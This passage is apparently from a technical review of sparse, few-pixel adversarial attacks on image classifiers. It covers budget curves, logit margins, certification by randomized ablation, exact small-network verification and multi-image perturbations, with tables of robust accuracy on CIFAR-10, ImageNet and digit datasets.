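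A constant share of changed pixels fits the attacks on real networks worst. Twenty pixels are the same share of a CIFAR-10 image as 980 pixels are of an ImageNet crop, yet changing 100 pixels was enough to bring all five ImageNet networks below 15% accuracy. A constant number fits poorly for the standard networks and the XCiTs, though the two ResNet-18s come fairly close to it. The measured ratios, from 1.6 to about 10, suggest that larger images need more changed pixels but a smaller share of their total. The square root lies within that range, but the networks differ in so many other ways that the evidence for that particular rate is weak.

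## What do the curves show about a network's margin?

A budget curve shows how far images lie from the decision boundary, measured by the number of pixels changed. It does not show their logit margins, because doubling all the logits doubles every margin but does not move the boundary, so the curve stays the same.

For a linear classifier, the L∞ distance is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute slopes, and the L2 distance is the margin divided by the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses these formulas to compute exact guarantees for classifiers that end in a single linear layer. For pixel counts, the attacker ranks the pixels by the largest effect each can have, then adds up the effects from the largest down until they reach the margin.

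The table compares two invented linear classifiers that give a CIFAR-10 image the same margin of 1.5. Classifier A is the earlier example, in which all slopes are 0.02. In classifier B, one pixel has slopes of 0.6 and all the others have slopes of 0.002. Every colour value has its full range available.

| Distance to the boundary | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.024 (about 6/255) | 0.19 (about 48/255) |
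| L2 | 1.35 | 1.44 |
| Pixels | 25 | 1 |

B withstands a dense L∞ attack almost eight times as strong as A does, yet a single pixel is enough to change its label.

Training against L∞ attacks may push networks towards B. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) study networks with one hidden layer as the amount of data and the number of neurons grow and the permitted attack shrinks. They prove that an objective closely related to this training then leads to an accurate classifier that balances a small average sum of absolute slopes against low complexity. Penalising such a sum tends to leave a few large slopes and many near zero. In their two-dimensional example, parts of the boundary ran parallel to an axis, so changing one coordinate was enough to cross them. The proof doesn't cover deep networks or deal directly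 with sparse attacks.

### Medians from the budget curves

With an ideal attack, the budget curve would give the distribution of minimum pixel counts. The drop in robust accuracy from k − 1 to k pixels would be the share of images whose minimum count is exactly k. The median minimum count for correctly labelled images would be the smallest budget at which robust accuracy is at most half of clean accuracy.

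The table gives estimates of this median for four CIFAR-10 networks. They are based on Zhong and Liu's clean accuracies and the ensemble's results in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, with interpolation between the tested budgets.

| Network | Half of clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at the nearest budgets | Estimated median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.0% | 93.9% at 0 pixels, 20.6% at 3 | 2 |
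| Trained against L∞ attacks | 43.7% | 44.3% at 5 pixels, 23.6% at 10 | 5 or 6 |
| Trained against L2 attacks | 44.9% | 59.7% at 5 pixels, 31.3% at 10 | 8 |
| Trained against sparse attacks (sAT) | 42.3% | 47.2% at 15 pixels, 35.2% at 20 | 17 |

The standard network's median is the least certain in relative terms, because there are no results for budgets between zero and three pixels. A median of 1 would mean that changing a single pixel fools the network on half of the images, but Vargas and Su's one-pixel attack fooled a similar network on a third.

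The number of pixels needed to fool a network also varies widely between images. On the L∞-trained network, the ensemble still fails on a tenth of the correctly labelled images at about 17 pixels, three times the median.

All of these figures are upper estimates, since a better attack can only lower them. Adding the successes of an early version of Gradient-guided Random Search lowers the L∞-trained network's robust accuracy at five pixels from 44.3% to 42.3%, which puts its estimated median at 5 instead of 6. The error could be larger for the sTRADES network. Its robust accuracy at 20 pixels is 61.7% against the ensemble, which suggests a median well above 20. But the patch attack lowers that accuracy to 46.7%, just above half of the network's clean accuracy (half is 44.9%), so the true median could easily be below 20.

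### A lower limit from the logit margin

A lower limit on the pixel count takes a proof rather than a failed attack, and the simplest proof uses the logit margin m. Suppose that changing one pixel can never lower the margin by more than L. An attacker who changes k pixels can be thought of as changing them one after another, so the margin at the end is at least

m − k × L.

The label can't change while this is above zero, so the attacker must change at least m/L pixels. With m = 10 and L = 3, that means at least four.

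L is hard to choose because it has to hold for every pixel and every colour, including in images where the attacker has already changed other pixels. Trying all 8,192 extreme one-pixel changes on the clean image covers only the first pixel changed. The average effect of 2.38 per changed pixel on the standard CIFAR-10 network can't serve as L, because some pixels have a larger effect and the guarantee is false if L is too small. If L is too large, the guarantee is useless. With L = 20, for example, the same margin of 10 shows only that the attacker must change at least one pixel.

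Slopes don't provide a safe value for L, because the error in predictions made from them depends on λ, the limit on how quickly the slopes change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does not estimate λ. In a ReLU network, the slopes jump wherever a unit switches on or off, so no finite λ holds across the jump.

Even with a correct L, the lower limit on the number of pixels can be too low, because the calculation uses the most damaging pixel's effect for every pixel. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) shows how to avoid this when the margin is a linear function of the image. In that case, the most that k pixels can reduce the margin is the sum of the k largest single-pixel effects. In the earlier example, the margin is 10 and the effects are 4, 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Dividing 10 by the largest effect gives a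 lower limit of three pixels, but adding up the effects shows that the attacker needs all five.

Most fast verification methods work only with convex sets, so Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen determine the smallest convex set that contains every permitted sparse perturbation. This set is the overlap of the box of valid colours and a second shape, which contains all changes that add up to at most k when each is measured as a fraction of the range available to it. The second shape alone gives a much looser limit because it lets a pixel move past the end of its range, even though in high dimensions its volume is almost the same as the overlap's.

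A deep network isn't linear, so a verifier builds a linear function that stays below the margin for every permitted perturbation. If the minimum of that function is above zero, no permitted perturbation can change the label. When more pixels may change, the function has to lie further below the true margin, so this method by itself soon fails to prove anything as the pixel budget grows.

### Guarantees from images with missing pixels

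*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) avoids the problem by changing the classifier. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, keeps only s randomly chosen pixels in each, labels each copy using a network trained on such copies, and outputs the most common label.

Suppose the attacker changes k of the image's d pixels. A copy that keeps none of them is the same before and after the attack, so the network's answer to it can't change. The chance that a copy keeps none of the changed pixels is

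(d − s)/d × (d − s − 1)/(d − 1) × …, with k factors.

Let D be 1 minus this chance, i.e. the share of copies in which at least one changed pixel appears. If the correct label wins a share p of the copies of the clean image, its share after the attack is at least p − D, even if every affected copy turns against it. The correct label is therefore safe if

p − D > 0.5.

Take a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, 45 of which remain in each copy. For an attack on eight pixels, the chance that a copy keeps none of them is

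739/784 × 738/783 × … × 732/777 ≈ 0.622,

so D is 0.378. If the network labels 90% of the copies correctly, at least 52.2% stay correct and the digit is safe. For nine pixels D rises to 0.414, which leaves only 48.6%, and the guarantee fails. At 12 pixels D exceeds 0.5. With 45 pixels kept, no digit can have a guarantee for more than 11 changed pixels, however easy it is to recognise.

Keeping fewer pixels makes D smaller but leaves the network less of the image to classify. Accuracy on digits was 32% with five pixels kept. With 100 kept, it was 98.75%, but the median guarantee fell to four pixels, compared with a best of eight.

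| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy on clean images | Median guaranteed pixel count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 7 |
| ImageNet (400 images) | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 16 |

These medians count mislabelled images as having no guarantee. Among the correctly labelled ImageNet photographs, the median is 33. Since nobody can test them all, Levine and Feizi estimate p from 10,000 random copies of each image, and each guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

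The input must also show which pixels are missing. Levine and Feizi store each colour value v together with 1 − v and mark a missing pixel with zeros, which no real colour produces. A scheme by Lee and colleagues from the same year instead replaced the dropped pixels with random colours, which makes the real pixels hard to tell from the false ones. Its median guarantee covered changes to four pixels on digits and one colour value on ImageNet.

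The guarantee of seven pixels on CIFAR-10 and the standard network's attacked median of 2 aren't directly comparable, because they describe different classifiers. The ablation classifier is more robust and less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-18, which labels 93.0% of the clean images correctly. Levine and Feizi make a similar comparison when they suggest that their guarantees are tight because they are close to the pixel counts that attacks need on unprotected networks. This comparison can't show tightness, because a guarantee is tight only if an attack on the same classifier succeeds with little more than the guaranteed number of pixels.

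Such an attack on the digit classifier needed a median of 31 pixels on 275 images, compared with a guaranteed eight. The true median probably lies between the two. The guarantee assumes that every copy with a changed pixel will be misclassified, which an attacker will rarely achieve. The attack worked without gradients and may have missed solutions that change fewer pixels.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* cites later work by Jia and colleagues (2022) that extends such guarantees to a network's few most likely labels instead of only the first.

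### Exact answers for small networks

For small networks, a verifier can determine whether any recolouring of k pixels would change the label, without changing the classifier. In principle it checks every set of k pixels, but an image of a digit has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, so verifiers group them. If the label stays the same when all the pixels in a larger set may change at once, it also stays the same for every smaller set inside it. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) builds on collections of larger sets chosen so that every set of k pixels lies inside at least one. For example, the sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} cover all six pairs of the pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's tighter limit made this verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests.

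*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a second way of splitting the problem. Its verifier can start from the whole image and fix the changed pixels one at a time. If the label is safe whenever pixel 3 is among the five changed pixels, for example, the verifier can skip every set that contains pixel 3. If the linear limits still fail after all the splitting, it passes the remaining cases to a slow but exact solver. On five-pixel problems, it proved 641 of 740 cases within half an hour each, compared with 375 for the best earlier verifier.

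Deng and colleagues first attacked the images and then tried to verify only those that survived. Their results therefore give lower and upper bounds on the true budget curve. In each cell of the table, the lower number is how many of the 100 images were proved robust, and the higher number is how many no known attack had broken. A single number means the two are equal.

| Network | Correct, clean | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | 6 pixels |
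|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 512 neurons, trained against sparse changes | 100 | 90 | 70–72 | 52–57 | 29–46 |
| Digits, 1,000 neurons | 99 | 91 | 81–82 | 47–68 | 13–59 |
| The same network, adapted by training against sparse changes | 100 | 89 | 80 | 61–70 | 29–60 |
| Clothing, 4,504 neurons | 86 | 68 | 54–60 | 32–54 | 4–47 |

For the 512-neuron network, this gives an exact median minimum pixel count of 6, because at least 52 of the 100 images withstand every five-pixel change and at most 46 withstand every six-pixel change. The attack found every vulnerable image at three pixels and missed at most two at four. This is some evidence that attacks work well on small networks, but it doesn't apply to networks like sTRADES, whose training makes attacks fail.

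In the two 1,000-neuron rows, training against sparse changes seems to have helped prove robustness more than it improved resistance to the attack. At six pixels, the number of images proven robust rose from 13 to 29, while the number the attack failed to break rose from 59 to 60.

CIFAR-10 is much harder to verify. Deng and colleagues tested ten images with a budget of three pixels on a network with 4,852 neurons. Of the nine that the network labelled correctly, known attacks had broken four, the verifier proved four safe, and one was left undecided. All their networks are far smaller than those behind the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet budget curves, and those larger networks still have no lower bound on the margin.

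### How many directions lead across the boundary

A minimum pixel count gives the distance from an image to the nearest wrong label, but it doesn't show whether the wrong labels begin at a few isolated points or across a wide area. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried to measure this by counting how many directions at right angles to one another lead from an image to a wrong label.

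If the boundary is flat and the attacker may move n times the distance to it, the number of mutually perpendicular directions that reach it is n², rounded down and limited by the number of dimensions. To see why, suppose the shortest path to the boundary runs along the diagonal of a cube in n² dimensions. The cube's edges are perpendicular to one another, and a step along any edge makes 1/n as much progress toward the boundary as an equal step along the diagonal. Moving n times the shortest distance along any edge direction therefore just reaches the boundary. The paper's formula for applying this rule inverts the ratio of the permitted distance to the distance to the boundary, but its lemma is correct.

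On handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues allowed changes with an L2 size of up to 5, equal to turning 25 pixels from black to white. They found an average of 44 directions per digit that fooled a fully connected network and 15 that fooled a convolutional one. The most vulnerable digits had more than 200. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the fully connected network 99% of the time and the convolutional one 80% of the time, so the wrong labels fill connected regions rather than scattered pockets.

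The number 44 depends on the limit as well as the network, though. By the rule for a flat boundary, it corresponds to a distance of 0.75, and doubling the limit to 10 would raise it to about 177. It also doesn't measure how many pixels must change. With a limit of 5, classifier A from the start of this section has 13 such directions and classifier B has 12, although one needs 25 changed pixels and the other needs only one.

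Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far digits lie from the boundary in three kinds of direction. The distance was shortest in the direction an attack had found, averaging 1.64 for one network. It was longer towards the nearest test image of another class, and longest in random directions. In the attack's direction, that network's boundary was on average only 0.63 from the boundary of an adversarially trained network, compared with 0.32 from that of an undefended one. This early form of adversarial training had therefore not moved the boundary very far.

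### One perturbation, many labels

Fort found that a single dense perturbation could make a classifier give every one of about 160 images the wrong label chosen for it. He uses this to estimate how many separate regions of confident labels surround an image. In his model, a random perturbation moves each image into a random region, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the wanted label. The chance that n images all get their wanted labels is 1 in 1,000ⁿ, so there must be about 1,000ⁿ regions. For n around 100, this gives about 10³⁰⁰ regions.

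The estimate assumes that regions are small cells that a perturbation hits by chance, but multi-attacks don't require so many regions. Suppose there are two labels and three images, each with one flat boundary nearby, and each boundary depends on a different colour value. An attacker can set the three values separately and reach all eight combinations of labels. Fort's formula would give eight regions around each image, but there are two.

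His result shows that the network's slopes differ from image to image. In a linear classifier with two labels, the same perturbation shifts every image's score by the same amount. If one image has a score of +1 and another −1, no single perturbation can swap their labels. A multi-attack on 160 images with arbitrary targets would be practically impossible if the slopes were the same everywhere.

Other experiments in the paper suggest that the boundary is strongly curved. Fort found a flat two-dimensional slice through image space in which the regions of one label spell "AGI" and another region is shaped like a tortoise. A linear classifier can't produce such a slice, because its regions are always convex. He also found a perturbation that turned a bird into a "nematode" and kept that label at every tested strength up to about 160 times the original. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels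 were easier to multi-attack, and averaging several networks made multi-attacks harder.

These perturbations change the whole image, and they required amplitudes well above 8/255 even for the largest images. They provide information about the wider region around an image, whereas a budget curve measures the nearest part of the decision boundary.

### From a few pixels to distance in general

If changing k pixels alters a label, the decision boundary is within an L2 distance of √(3k), because the change covers at most 3k colour values and each moves by at most 1. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, whose median is two pixels, this limit is 2.45. The limit is loose, since an attacker who can spread the change over the whole image usually needs a much smaller L2 change. A sparse attack gives no useful limit under L∞, because the limit is then 1, the most any value can move.

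The same arithmetic also works in reverse, converting an L2 guarantee into one for pixels. If the network misclassifies no image within a distance r, an attacker must change more than r²/3 pixels. At the common limit of r = 0.5, that is 0.08 pixels, so the guarantee doesn't rule out even a one-pixel attack. The guarantee would have to extend to a distance of 2.45 to rule out two-pixel attacks, and to 7.1 to rule out 17-pixel attacks.

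A network's margin can also grow by one measure and shrink by another. Levine and Feizi list earlier results on handwritten digits for the attack they used on their own classifier. The attack had to change a median of nine pixels on an unprotected network, but only four on a network trained to withstand L∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, L∞ training instead raised the median from about two to five or six.
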